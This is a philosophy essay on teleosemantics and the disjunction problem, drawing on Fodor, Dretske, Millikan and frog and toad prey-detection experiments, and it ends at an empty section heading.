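# Content indeterminacy and the disjunction problem in teleosemantics

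## Representation, error and biological function

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind on which a mental state's meaning depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Those functions usually come from past selection. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published early versions in 1984, and Fred Dretske published another in 1986. The most persistent objection to all of these theories is that selection does not settle what a state means. When a frog snaps at a passing fly, some state of its brain triggers the snap. The evolutionary history of frogs seems to fit the claim that this state means "fly" about as well as the claim that it means "food" or "small dark moving thing". Philosophers call a theory's failure to select one content from several candidates "content indeterminacy". Since 2018 they have had much the same argument about trained neural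 networks.

### Content, vehicle and misrepresentation

Someone glimpses a piece of crumpled paper blowing along the street and takes it for a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses this case to distinguish a representation's vehicle, target and content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, here some pattern of activity in the person's neurons. The target is what the state is supposed to represent on this occasion, which is the paper. The content is what the state represents as being the case, here that there is a cat, and is therefore the condition under which the state is correct. There is no cat, so the person has misrepresented the paper. In general, misrepresentation is the occurrence of a representation whose content does not hold.

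Vehicles of representation are ordinary physical things, such as sound waves, marks on paper and arrangements of neurons. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives these examples and asks how any of them could be about something as remote as the moons of Saturn. A sentence has content because speakers interpret it, but interpreting a sentence is usually understood as having a thought with the same content, so the thought's content needs explaining too. If that requires another act of interpretation, the explanation never ends. So at least some states must have content without anybody interpreting them.

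In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) said that an explanation of representation should have the form "R represents S if and only if C", where the condition C contains no words such as "means", "refers" or "intends". Philosophers call a theory of this kind naturalistic. The rule matters later because several promising repairs turn out to break it.

A theory of content must also allow for error. Smoke means fire in a sense that leaves no room for error, because if there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this natural meaning and contrasts it with the meaning of sentences and thoughts, which can be meaningful even when they are false. A theory on which the walker's state could never be wrong would describe something like natural meaning.

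### The crude causal theory and the disjunction problem

Fodor knew of only two relations proposed for the condition C, resemblance and causation. He quickly rejected resemblance because it runs in both directions and representation does not. A sitter resembles the portrait but does not represent it. Resemblance also cannot settle which individual a thought is about, since a thought about one tiger is not about another tiger that looks just like it. Causation does better on both counts because it runs only from cause to effect and relates particular things, as when one particular tiger leaves a particular set of tracks.

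According to the simplest causal theory, which Fodor later named the crude causal theory, a type of state represents whatever causes states of that type. To apply this theory to the walker, we will call the walker's type of state R.

1. R represents whatever causes Rs. (This is the theory.)
2. Cats cause Rs, so cats belong in the content of R.
3. This evening a piece of crumpled paper caused an R.
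4. By step 1, crumpled paper belongs in the content of R as well. So R means "cat or crumpled paper".
5. There is crumpled paper in the street. The condition "cat or crumpled paper" therefore holds, and the walker's state is correct.

Producing an R in response to paper is then no longer a mistake. The same is true for any other cause, because whatever produces an R becomes part of R's content. In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins discusses a parallel case, in which a cat is taken for a dog, and writes, "Misrepresentation is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content."

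The disjunction problem is to explain why a state that both As and Bs cause means A and not "A or B". Fodor named the problem, and his 1984 version of it starts from correlation. Suppose that situations of type S cause most Rs and situations of another type, T, cause the rest. He called these remaining Rs "wild". A causal theorist would like to say that R means S and that the wild Rs are errors. But R correlates better with "S or T" than with S alone, since some Rs occur without S but every R occurs with one or the other. A theory that identifies R's content with whatever R correlates with best must therefore say that R means "S or T", and then the wild Rs are not errors.

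One might answer that only reliable causes should count, and that paper hardly ever causes Rs. Cummins has two replies. First, if the circumstances are described in enough detail (the dusk, the wind, the corner of the eye), paper does reliably cause an R in those circumstances. Second, some mistakes are systematic. A person who takes every shrew for a mouse has a state that shrews reliably cause, and is wrong about shrews every time. The second reply is more damaging, because a stricter standard of reliability might exclude paper but would still count shrews.

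Even if the crude theory could exclude errors, it would still get some contents wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories points out that a friend's talk about a childhood dog can remind someone of a childhood cat. Nobody has made a mistake, but because talk about a dog caused the thought about a cat, the crude theory includes dog talk in the thought's content. Such cases are common, because people often think about absent things.

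### Functions that can go unperformed

A natural repair is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions. Bad light is not a normal condition, so the paper no longer counts. Fodor asked what justifies sorting conditions this way, and he pressed the question by comparing a thermometer with a coin.

The height of the column in a thermometer depends on the air temperature and on there being a vacuum in the tube. If the vacuum fails, we say that the thermometer gives a false reading of the temperature. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies a little with the temperature of the air and a little with the temperature of the person's body. If either temperature is constant, the diameter tracks the other. There seems to be no reason to say either that the coin represents air temperature, with body heat as a source of error, or that it represents body temperature, with the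 air as the source of error. Unlike the coin's diameter, a thermometer is *for* something. Fodor concluded that we need a purpose to justify saying that the abnormal cases still represent what the normal ones do.

This is awkward for a theorist who wants to keep to the naturalistic rule. A thermometer has its purpose because people intended it to measure temperature, and an intention is itself a state with content. The theorist therefore needs purposes that nobody intended. In 1984 Fodor thought it plausible that such purposes exist in nature, but he soon changed his mind and became one of the most persistent critics of the approach.

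The usual source for such purposes is natural selection, and the usual example is the heart. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound with every beat, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and breed, so only the pumping helps explain why there are hearts today. The etiological function of a trait is the effect that explains why selection favoured traits of that type. Karen Neander gave a standard definition in 1991, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In paraphrase, an organ's function is to do whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and so caused selection to favour the genotype behind the organ.

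This definition requires neither a designer nor a working organ. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did and not on what this one can do. This is the main reason teleosemantics has mostly relied on etiological functions and not on their chief rival, causal role functions. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes the causal role account, on which a function is any causal role that a part plays within a larger system, so producing pressure waves also counts as a function of the heart. If a part's function is just something it is disposed to do, then a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping, and its failure to pump does not count as a malfunction.

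Something can have a function that it often fails to perform, even when it is undamaged. Papineau gives the example of sperm. Nearly all of them die without fertilising an egg, but fertilisation is still their function because the few successes are what matter to reproduction.

If the walker's visual system has the function of producing Rs when a cat is there, it fails to perform that function when the paper sets off an R. (For something as specific as cats, the relevant selection may be learning rather than evolution, which several of these theories allow.) R still means "cat", just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping, and R's content does not include the paper. Error, which the crude causal theory made impossible, is then a failure to perform a function.

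Fodor pointed out in 1984 that if wild cases are those in which the mechanism is working abnormally, then a mechanism that is working normally can produce only truths. That seems mistaken, since there may be nothing wrong with the walker's eyes. The sperm suggest a way out, because a healthy sperm can fail through no defect of its own. Teleosemanticists still disagree about whether a healthy perceptual system can also fail just because its surroundings are unfavourable, and the answer makes a large difference to what they say about frogs.

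### The frog and its candidate contents

Philosophers discuss a simplified frog; physiologists have made recordings from the eyes of real frogs, and the facts are messier. When something small and dark moves across the frog's visual field, its brain enters a state that makes it snap its tongue toward the object. The object is usually a fly, which the frog eats, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet from an air gun. The problem is to say what the brain state represents.

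On the crude causal theory, the frog's state would have to represent "fly or pellet or anything else that sets it off". Teleosemantics can do better. Bergman (2021) explains in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that some ancestral frogs may well have snapped at pellets or the like, but doing so did not help their line to survive. Being a pellet is therefore not part of the content, for the same reason that thumping is not part of the heart's function.

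That still leaves several candidate contents, meaning contents that the theory allows for the same state. Four come up often: a certain pattern of light on the retina, a small dark moving thing, a fly, and frog food. Unlike the thump, each helps explain how ancestral frogs got fed. Bergman, following Neander, arranges the last three in a series in which the frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. The retinal pattern comes earlier still, since the frog tracks all of these by means of the light reaching its eye.

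Whether the frog is wrong in a given case depends on which candidate content is correct. A healthy fly, a lead pellet and a poisoned fly might each fly past. All three are small, dark and moving, and we can suppose that they produce the same pattern on the frog's retina. "Food" here means something that nourishes a frog, so a poisoned fly is a fly but not food.

| Candidate content | Healthy fly | Lead pellet | Poisoned fly |
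|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal pattern | correct | correct | correct |
| Small dark moving thing | correct | correct | correct |
| Fly | correct | wrong | correct |
| Frog food | correct | wrong | wrong |

The top two rows match only because of the choice of stimuli. If an experimenter shines the right pattern straight into the frog's eye, with no small object in front of it, a state that means "small dark moving thing" is wrong, while a state that means "this retinal pattern" is correct. The healthy fly doesn't help us choose between the candidates, because it counts as a success on all of them. This is partly why it is so hard to settle the question by looking at cases in which frogs did well. It is even harder if two of the properties are coextensive, meaning they belong to exactly the same things, as they would in a pond where every small dark moving thing was a fly.

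Hearts, too, have a series of effects. A heart pumps blood, which circulates oxygen and so keeps the animal alive, and selection favoured hearts for all of this. Physiologists don't need to choose one of these effects as *the* function. The choice is harder to avoid with the frog, because it determines which snaps count as mistakes. Suppose a frog snaps at 65 healthy flies, 5 poisoned ones and 30 bits of drifting debris. The frog, the pond and the evolutionary history are the same however we describe its state, but the frog made no mistakes if the state means "small dark moving thing", 30 if it means "fly", and 35 if it means "frog food".

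If a theory cannot determine which of the candidate contents is correct, then under that theory there is no fact about whether the frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. If an observer settled the matter by deciding to describe the frog's visual system as a fly detector or as a food detector, the content would depend on that decision, as the thermometer's purpose depends on its makers' intentions. The theory would then be explaining content by appeal to a mind that already has content.

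## Experiments on prey detection in frogs and toads, from 1953

The frog in the philosophers' example is a composite of findings about frogs and toads. The idea that it responds to small dark moving things comes from recordings that physiologists made from frogs' eyes in the 1950s. Much of the evidence about the brain state that causes the snap comes from later experiments on toads, which are choosier than the frog in the example.

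### Fly detectors and bug perceivers

In 1953 the physiologist Horace Barlow recorded from ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, in retinas he had removed from frogs. Each ganglion cell responds to light in its own patch of the retina, its receptive field. Some, called "on-off" cells, fire both when a light comes on and when it goes off. Their receptive fields were about as wide as a fly looks from a frog's striking distance. Barlow concluded that these cells are "matched to the stimulus and act as fly detectors" (quoted in Wikipedia's article *Feature detection (nervous system)*).

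Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, thought that the usual stimulus, a small spot of light, could mislead. If cells in the eye respond to patterns, switching spots on and off will not reveal which ones, so they showed the frog objects instead. They laid a leopard frog on a cork platform under a moist cloth, where it kept still, and put an electrode into its optic nerve or into the optic tectum, the part of the midbrain where the fibres end. In front of the eye they set an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, matte grey on the inside. They held the objects against the inside with small magnets and moved them by sliding a larger magnet over the outside. They measured sizes in degrees of visual angle (one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length).

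They found four main classes of fibre. Contrast detectors fire when a sharp edge enters a field about 2° wide, and keep firing if the edge stays there. Moving-edge detectors, with fields of about 12°, fire only while an edge is moving. Dimming detectors fire when the light dims over an area of about 15°. The remaining class, the convexity detectors, impressed the experimenters most.

A convexity detector responds to a dark object of 3° or less that moves through its field, but not to a long straight edge. When the experimenters moved a dark 8° square through a 7° field, the fibre stayed silent if a side went first and fired well if a corner did. Objects lighter than the background had almost no effect. The experimenters also waved a large colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye and got no response. They got an excellent response when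 they moved a fly-sized object, 1° across, over the photograph, but none when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and the name stuck. Barlow had used the name "fly detectors" for the on-off cells, which are the moving-edge detectors of the 1959 classification. Two laboratories had therefore given nearly the same name to different cells, which suggests that common knowledge of the frog's diet strongly influenced the name. In a 1964 paper on the rabbit's retina, Barlow and two co-authors agreed with much of what Lettvin's group had said, but added, "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, 2014).

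Lettvin's group named fibres by what they measure, which they took to be how much a stimulus has of "that quality which excites the fiber maximally". By that rule, a convexity detector measures something like the presence of a small, dark, rounded object that moves against its background. Calling it a "bug" detector further relies on bugs being the things in a frog's surroundings that usually fit this description. The stimuli the group described for these fibres were mostly disks, squares, strips and dots. Their frogs lay still throughout, so there was no snapping to compare with the firing.

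The neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert reports in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that the physiologists Otto-Joachim Grüsser and Ursula Grüsser-Cornehls measured the responses of all four retinal cell classes and rejected the view that one of them is a fly or bug detector. They also found no cells in the tectum that seemed suited to recognising prey, and they inferred that a frog does not recognise what it sees before it reacts.

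### Worms and antiworms

Ewert disagreed and used a different method. He first treated the toad's brain as a black box and measured which objects set off prey-catching. He then looked for cells whose responses followed the same pattern.

A common toad catches prey in a fixed order. It turns toward the prey, follows it, fixates it, snaps, gulps, and cleans its mouth. In *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, Ewert, Borchers and von Wietersheim (1978) took the turn as a sign that the toad had already sorted the object as prey, because toads rarely turn toward something without the features of prey. They counted turns per minute while a black dummy moved past on a white background at 20° per second. At that speed the dummy covers 1,200° in a minute, so a toad following it in 40° turns would make 30 turns a minute.

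The experimenters started with a square dummy with sides of 2.5 mm, which spans 2° at the 7 cm distance they used. They lengthened it in steps to two, four, eight and ten times its original side, so the longest stripe measured 20° by 2°. The laboratory called a stripe a "worm" when it moved along its long axis and an "antiworm" when it moved at right angles to that axis.

Ewert tested 20 toads with stripes that moved lengthwise ("worms") or crosswise ("antiworms"). Lengthening the worm made it more effective, within limits, but lengthening the antiworm made the toads turn less and less often. In another series, Ewert enlarged squares, which changes both dimensions at once, so the two effects compete. Small squares attract toads, while large moving ones make them withdraw.

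To express how well toads tell the two stripes apart, Ewert and colleagues used an index:

D = (R_W − R_A) / (R_W + R_A)

R_W is the average response to a worm and R_A is the average response to the same stripe presented as an antiworm. If toads made 30 turns a minute to the worm and 10 to the antiworm, D would be 20/40, or 0.5. D would be 1 if they ignored the antiworm and 0 if they responded equally to both. The index works equally well for a cell's firing rate, so one can compare cells with toads.

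The same small, dark piece of card, moving at the same speed, can be a worm or an antiworm depending on how its shape is oriented relative to its direction of travel. Ewert found that this relation matters whichever way the card moves, so a horizontal stripe counts as a worm when it travels sideways but as an antiworm when it travels up or down.

Young toads make the distinction as soon as they have changed from tadpoles, before they have any experience of catching prey. Tadpoles, which eat plants, do not make it. The basic preference must therefore come from evolution rather than learning, although it sharpens as the toad grows up. It also varies between species, and is strongest in the common toad and weakest in water frogs. This variation is a reason for caution when philosophers generalize from Ewert's toads to "the frog".

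Another result partly shows how the preference works. Toads snap at the front end of a black worm on a white background. When Ewert used a white worm on a black background, they snapped at the back end and usually missed. In both cases they aimed where the passing worm darkened the scene, which is at the leading edge of a black worm and the trailing edge of a white one. Aiming there works well as long as the prey is darker than its background.

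### From the retina to the tectum and thalamus

Fibres from the toad's retina run mainly to the optic tectum and the pretectal thalamus, which lies just in front of the tectum. Each region contains a map of the retina, so neighbouring points in the visual field correspond to neighbouring points in that region.

Ewert and colleagues recorded from single cells in all three places while worms and antiworms of the same angular sizes crossed the cells' receptive fields. For each class of cell, they plotted firing rate against stripe length and calculated how well the shape of that curve correlated with the curve for the toads' turning, with 1 being a perfect match.

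| Cell class | Location | Cells recorded | Correlation for antiworms | Correlation for worms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | retina | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| R3 | retina | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R4 | retina | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| TH3 | pretectal thalamus | 21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| T5(1) | optic tectum | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| T5(2) | optic tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The correlations for worms are the same for every class of cell, so only those for antiworms distinguish the classes. Only the T5(2) cells match the toads' behaviour closely for both. The correlations are limited evidence, because each curve is based on five lengths of stripe, and a correlation compares the shapes of two curves but ignores how strongly the cells fire. The toads were also paralysed during the recordings, so the curves for cells and for behaviour came from separate experiments.

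Ewert explains the response of T5(2) cells as roughly the excitation they receive from T5(1) cells minus the inhibition they receive from TH3 cells. T5(1) cells respond more as an object gets longer in its direction of movement, and TH3 cells respond more as it gets longer across that direction. A worm therefore produces plenty of excitation and little inhibition, an antiworm produces strong inhibition, and a large square produces a good deal of both. The fibres of T5(2) cells run to the medulla, at the base of the brain, where they reach the groups of nerve cells that control the jaw and tongue.

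None of the cells that Ewert and colleagues recorded responded to only one configuration. The T5(2) cells fire much more for some shapes than for others, but they still fire a little for many things that are not worms. Ewert therefore advises against calling them worm detectors. Like toads, they respond to wormlike objects "preferably but not exclusively". He prefers "prey detectors" because he takes their firing rate to measure the probability that an object belongs to the category toads treat as prey.

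### Recordings from moving toads

Later, Ewert's group recorded from T5(2) cells in freely moving toads, linking the cells' firing to behaviour, which the 1959 experiments had not done. When a stripe presented as a worm entered a cell's receptive field at the side of the toad's view, the firing rate rose steeply, and the toad began to turn shortly after the rate peaked. Another cell, with a receptive field straight ahead, fired rapidly just before the toad snapped and stopped firing during the snap. When the same stripe was presented as an antiworm, it produced one or two impulses, and the toad sat motionless.

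The timing is evidence against Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls's view that a toad recognises prey only by making the movements that catch it. That view makes it hard to explain a cell that distinguishes prey from other things before the toad first turns. Ewert adds that toads snap at the same objects they turn toward, so they have already picked out the prey by the time they turn.

Experiments on moving toads also showed a difference between retinal and tectal cells that experiments on paralysed toads had missed. The experimenters moved squares of various sizes around a toad at various distances. Retinal cells responded to the angle that a square filled at the eye, while tectal cells responded to its actual size. A 5 mm square at 7 cm and a 10 mm square at 14 cm fill the same angle, and only the tectal cells responded to them differently. This counts against the suggestion that the toad's state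 represents a pattern of light on the retina, at least if the pattern is simple. The toad still has to judge distance from cues such as the focusing of its lens and the way images shift when it moves, so a defender of that suggestion could reply that the state represents a more complicated pattern that unfolds over time.

### Electrical stimulation and lesions

Ewert also produced prey-catching with no prey in view. When he passed a current through the layer of the tectum that contains T5(2) cells, the toad turned or snapped toward the part of space that the stimulated point maps. Stimulating the pretectal thalamus instead made toads flee or show other avoidance behaviour when there was nothing to avoid. A toad that snaps because of an electrode is in error on any of the four usual candidate contents. The current must affect neighbouring cells too, so the experiment does not isolate the T5(2)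 cells as the cause. Ewert thinks a single T5(2) cell is probably not enough to release a snap.

Damage to the pretectal thalamus removes the inhibition. In one experiment the group recorded from a T5(2) cell, destroyed tissue in the thalamus on the same side with a second electrode, and kept recording. The cell had barely responded to the antiworm before the lesion, but afterwards it fired in a strong burst, and the toad turned toward the antiworm as if it were prey. Toads with such lesions try to catch anything that moves, including large objects, and no longer flee. They also respond to image motion caused by their own movements. David Ingle reported in 1973 that pretectal lesions release tectal cells from inhibition in frogs too.

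A theory that explains error by biological function can easily account for the toad with the lesion. Part of its brain is missing and the rest no longer does what it evolved to do, so its attacks on large objects are a malfunction. The healthy toad that turns toward a strip of cardboard is harder to explain, because no part of it is malfunctioning.

### Hunger, learning and later revisions

The same stripe does not always produce the same response. T5(2) cells respond very weakly to prey in well-fed toads, and also in unfed toads during the mating season, when males are looking for females. Ewert noticed the same effect in inattentive toads. Their cells responded weakly to the worm and the toads did not move, though the cells' firing still differed slightly between worm and antiworm. So the cells' activity depends partly on what is in view and partly on the toad's readiness to hunt, and a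 label such as "prey detector" leaves out the toad's readiness.

Learning can change what a toad treats as prey. A toad repeatedly fed by hand comes to treat large moving objects, including the hand, as prey. Ewert's group traced this change to a region of the forebrain, the posterior ventromedial pallium. When they disabled that region, the learned response vanished and the toad's original preferences returned, so the inborn selectivity had survived the training.

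Learning can also narrow what a toad will eat. Toads learn to avoid bumblebees after being stung, and in 1960 Lincoln Brower and colleagues tested toads with both bumblebees and robber flies that resemble them. This mimicry can protect the flies only if toads with experience of bees reject the flies on sight, even though the flies are good to eat. In a simpler form of learning, toads that repeatedly see the same wormlike dummy stop responding to it, but may respond fully to a second dummy of the same dimensions with different markings. Toads can evidently see more than length and width, even if they first identify prey by those features.

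Later research has complicated the circuit Ewert proposed in 1974, but has kept the inhibition from the thalamus. Some of this inhibition acts through neuropeptide Y, a chemical messenger that appears to weaken signals from the retina before they reach the tectal cells. Ewert has also moved away from his early idea of a "master system" in which the T5(2) cells recognise prey and command the turn. He now attributes each movement to several types of cell acting together, including T5(2). Frogs also tend to grasp long, wormlike prey with their jaws and strike at small, compact prey with the tongue. The idea of a single "snap" signal therefore simplifies both how the movement is controlled and how frogs catch prey.

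In 1994, Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth proposed a more radical revision, based on work on salamanders. They suggested that three types of tectal cell each get their response properties from one type of retinal cell, and send separate signals about size, movement and illumination to the medulla, where the signals first combine. On this view, no tectal cell would combine the features of prey. The evidence from toads is against this, because the tectal cells that project to the medulla respond to size, contrast and movement in combination, and losing input from the thalamus changes what they respond to.

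### Visible features and what they leave undecided

It is fairly clear that the common toad's cells and behaviour respond to an object that moves, is not too large, and is longer in its direction of movement than across it. "Small dark moving thing" is too loose a description for toads on any theory of content, because an antiworm fits it and a toad ignores antiworms. A more accurate description would include the relation between shape and movement, as Neander does in the theory of content she built partly on Ewert's results.

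Ewert calls the T5(2) cells prey detectors, but this label doesn't settle which candidate content they have, because he uses "prey" in two ways. He defines the prey category by what toads turn toward, which includes the cardboard worm. Elsewhere he describes the category as potential prey animals that are narrow and move lengthwise, such as beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes, which excludes the cardboard worm. A T5(2) cell's response to the dummy is correct under the first meaning and mistaken under the second, though the recording is the same under both.

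It is also hard to think of a further experiment of this kind that would settle what the state represents. If a cardboard stripe and a nourishing one looked and moved exactly alike, the cells would presumably fire equally for both. This result would be expected whether the state represents shape and movement or represents food and misrepresents the cardboard as food.

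## Dretske's learning period and his appeal to conditioning, 1981 to 1988

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske tried to explain content in terms of correlation. To allow for error, he treated a creature's learning period differently from the time afterwards. Objections to this theory led him to a teleological one, based on biological functions, in 1986, which he revised in 1988.

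### Information and the learning period

Dretske started from the mathematical theory of communication, which measures how far conditions at a receiver depend on conditions at a source. That theory deals in averages, whereas he wanted to know what information one particular signal carries. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it in this way:

r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

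Here r is the signal, s is an object, F is a property, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol, given the reading, is 1. Knowledge is itself a state with content, so Dretske's later theory leaves k out, at least for the simplest representations.

A probability of 1 is a strict requirement, but any lower threshold causes problems. If 0.9 were enough, a signal might make it 0.91 probable that an animal is brown and 0.91 probable that it has horns. If the two are independent, the probability that it is both is only about 0.83, so the signal would carry each piece of information but not the two together. Information could also be lost along a chain of copies, even if each copy met the threshold. Any lower threshold would also be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball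 without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to say that this person has the information that it is.

Almost anything could go wrong with an instrument, so Dretske calculates these probabilities while holding certain background conditions fixed, which he calls the channel conditions. For example, the spring in a meter could weaken, but we ignore that possibility as long as the spring is sound.

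Information in this sense cannot be false, because if the probability of a cow given the signal is 1, there is a cow. Dretske says misinformation is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Beliefs can be false, so he needed more than information to explain them, and he used maps as his model. A patch of blue ink means water at a certain place, even if the mapmaker made a mistake, because mapmakers gave blue ink the job of carrying that information. Dretske thought that neural states acquire such jobs through learning, without anyone assigning them. A state's content is the information that states of its type carried while the creature was learning, and mistakes can occur only after that.

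A child learning to recognise cows forms a brain state, COW. Her father shows her cows in good light until COW occurs when, and only when, she sees a cow. During the lessons, then, P(cow | COW) = 1. Months after the lessons end, she sees a horse on a dark night and COW occurs. This occurrence of COW does not carry the information that a cow is there, but it belongs to a type that acquired the function of carrying that information. It therefore means "cow" and is false. In Dretske's own example, a child who has learned what birds are sees an aeroplane and says "bird".

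### The horse during training

Fodor thought this ingenious but hopeless. He objected to it even while granting that the lessons went perfectly. The example of the cow and the horse illustrates his objection.

1. After the lessons, a horse on a dark night causes COW.
2. If the child had met such a horse during the lessons, it would have caused COW then too.
3. What information a state carries depends on lawful connections, and these cover what would have happened as well as what did happen.
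4. So during the lessons COW carried the information "cow or horse on a dark night".
5. That is therefore the content of COW, and the COW that the horse causes later is true.

Dretske could not easily give up step 3, because he needs lawful connections to distinguish information from coincidence. Fodor points out that Dretske had already relied on step 3 in another case. In that case, a planet has both H₂O and a different liquid, XYZ, and a person there learns the concept of water from samples of XYZ alone. Dretske held that this person's concept still covers both liquids.

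Dretske also relies on untried samples in the *Précis*. Everything a child learns to call water contains oxygen atoms, so one might ask why the child's concept is not "contains oxygen atoms". Dretske answers that the child would not respond the same way to rust or air. That is a good answer, but it depends on how the child would treat things not in the lessons, and the same test applied to the horse counts against "cow" as the content.

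Fodor considered a reply on Dretske's behalf. The teacher would have corrected the child if a horse had set off COW during the lessons, but not if a cow had. This favours "cow" as the content of COW, but only because the teacher meant the child to learn about cows. That intention itself has content, so a naturalistic theory of content cannot rely on it.

Another possible defence is to make daylight a channel condition, so that horses on dark nights no longer count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories replies, as Fodor's work suggests, that even if a state means one thing in good light, we need a reason to say that it means the same in bad light. In the dark, COW correlates with cows or horses.

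Fodor also denied that there is a principled point at which learning ends and ordinary use begins. Children use a word correctly one day and incorrectly the next. If learning never ends, there is no later period in which a use could count as a mistake. Dretske might define a learning period as one in which a perfect indicator develops, but Cummins, in the chapter after *Covariance II*, replies that there may then be no learning periods, since creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. The 1981 account of error also covers only learned states. Fodor, who believed that much of the mind's content is innate, complained that it left no way for innate information to be false.

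### The magnetic bacteria

In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske proposed that a state's content is what it has the function of indicating. Indication is the 1981 relation without k, so R indicates C if the probability of C, given R and the channel conditions, is 1. A state can have the function of indicating something and fail to indicate it. If someone fills a car's tank with water, the fuel gauge reads "full", and the reading is wrong because the gauge's function is to indicate fuel. Sunburn is correlated with exposure to ultraviolet light but does not represent it, because indicating exposure is not its function.

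People give a fuel gauge its function. Dretske wanted a case that didn't depend on people, which he called "nature's way of making a mistake", and he thought he might have found one in bacteria.

Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which align the cell with the surrounding magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward toward the north, so a bacterium that swims toward magnetic north also swims down. Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) describes how this takes the bacteria to the mud. This matters because they can live only without oxygen, and there is plenty of it near the surface but little in the sediment. In southern bacteria the magnetosomes point the other way, so they swim toward magnetic south, which is down in their hemisphere.

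A southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic still swims toward magnetic south, which takes it up into the surface water, where the oxygen kills it. A bar magnet held near a bacterium in its home waters can lead it upward in the same way. Both deaths look like the result of a mistake about where the oxygen-free water is.

Dretske himself saw that one could describe both cases as involving no mistake. The function of the magnetosomes may be to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, but it seems just as reasonable to say that it is to indicate the direction of the earth's magnetic field, or of whatever field surrounds them.

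| What the magnetosomes have the function of indicating | Home waters | Bar magnet nearby | Opposite hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of oxygen-free water | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Direction of the earth's field | correct | wrong | correct |
| Direction of the surrounding field | correct | correct | correct |

On the last description, the magnetosomes misrepresent only if they lose their polarity or something stops them from turning. The bacterium that follows the bar magnet to its death is unlucky, but its magnetosomes are accurate.

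The history of selection does not settle which description is right. Magnetosomes indicate oxygen-free water *by* indicating the direction of the field, so if selection favoured indicating the water, it also favoured indicating the field. (Millikan decides between them by asking what the magnetosomes do for the bacterium.) Any creature that has only one way of detecting a distant thing can be redescribed in the same way. Whenever it seems to be wrong about that thing, one can say that its state correctly represents some nearer link in the causal chain.

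It might not matter much if bacteria represent nothing definite, or nothing at all. But when a person sees a chair across the room and walks over to sit on it, her behavior suggests that she represents a solid object at a distance and not the light coming from it, and Dretske's theory has to explain why she does.

### Why conditioning leaves no closed list

His repair begins by giving the organism a second sensor. Surface water is usually warmer than deep water, so a temperature sensor would also help it avoid oxygen. Suppose that a signal from either sensor can put the organism into a state R, which makes it change direction. If conditions are good, R indicates the direction of oxygen-free water. It does not indicate anything about the magnetic field or a change of temperature, because either sensor can produce R without the other.

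Dretske recognised that this was not enough. R could still represent "the field points this way or the temperature has changed", in which case the bar magnet again causes no error, and adding more sensors only makes the disjunction longer.

He therefore turned to creatures capable of conditioning, in which a stimulus that regularly accompanies something important comes to produce the response to that thing. If our organism keeps meeting a certain chemical in oxygen-free water, the chemical may eventually produce R by itself, and later a certain level of darkness may do so too. If R's function had been to indicate one of the first two stimuli, that function must now have changed, and it must change again with every new association. Yet R serves the same need throughout, and serves it better as the organism learns. Dretske concluded that if R has a single function during all this learning,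 it can only be to indicate the condition that all these stimuli are signs of. Since the organism can always learn another sign, there is no closed list of nearby causes for R to represent instead.

The drawback is that only a creature able to keep learning new routes to the same distant thing can have states with determinate content. In *From Information to Intentionality* (1987), Loewer replied that conditioning ends at death. By then the creature has learned a finite number of routes, and no more nearby causes can be added to the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Loewer thought Dretske might appeal to routes that the creature *could* have learned, but was unsure whether this would work. It might not, because a creature could also learn misleading signs, and Dretske would have to exclude these without assuming what R represents. He would also be relying on what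 might have happened in learning, and Fodor used that kind of possibility to argue that the content of COW would include horses.

Even if the repair works, it excludes only causes that are nearer than the intended one, and a horse in a field is no nearer than a cow. A child might learn to recognise cows by their smell, their bells and their footprints, and a horse on a dark night would still set off COW. Cummins makes this point with mice and shrews. To keep shrews out of the content of a state that is supposed to mean "mouse", Dretske has to say that shrews would not produce it under optimal conditions. He then faces again the problem of specifying such conditions without assuming the content. Cummins adds that the functions no longer contribute to Dretske's argument, because a failure of correlation excludes the nearer causes.

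The learning requirement also makes it hard to explain errors in innate perception, such as the young toad's preference for wormlike shapes. Toads can learn to treat other things as prey, but Ewert's forebrain experiments suggest that this learning leaves the innate preference intact. If the innate mechanism cannot itself acquire new ways of detecting prey, its response to a cardboard strip does not seem to be a mistake on the 1986 theory.

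### What changed in 1988

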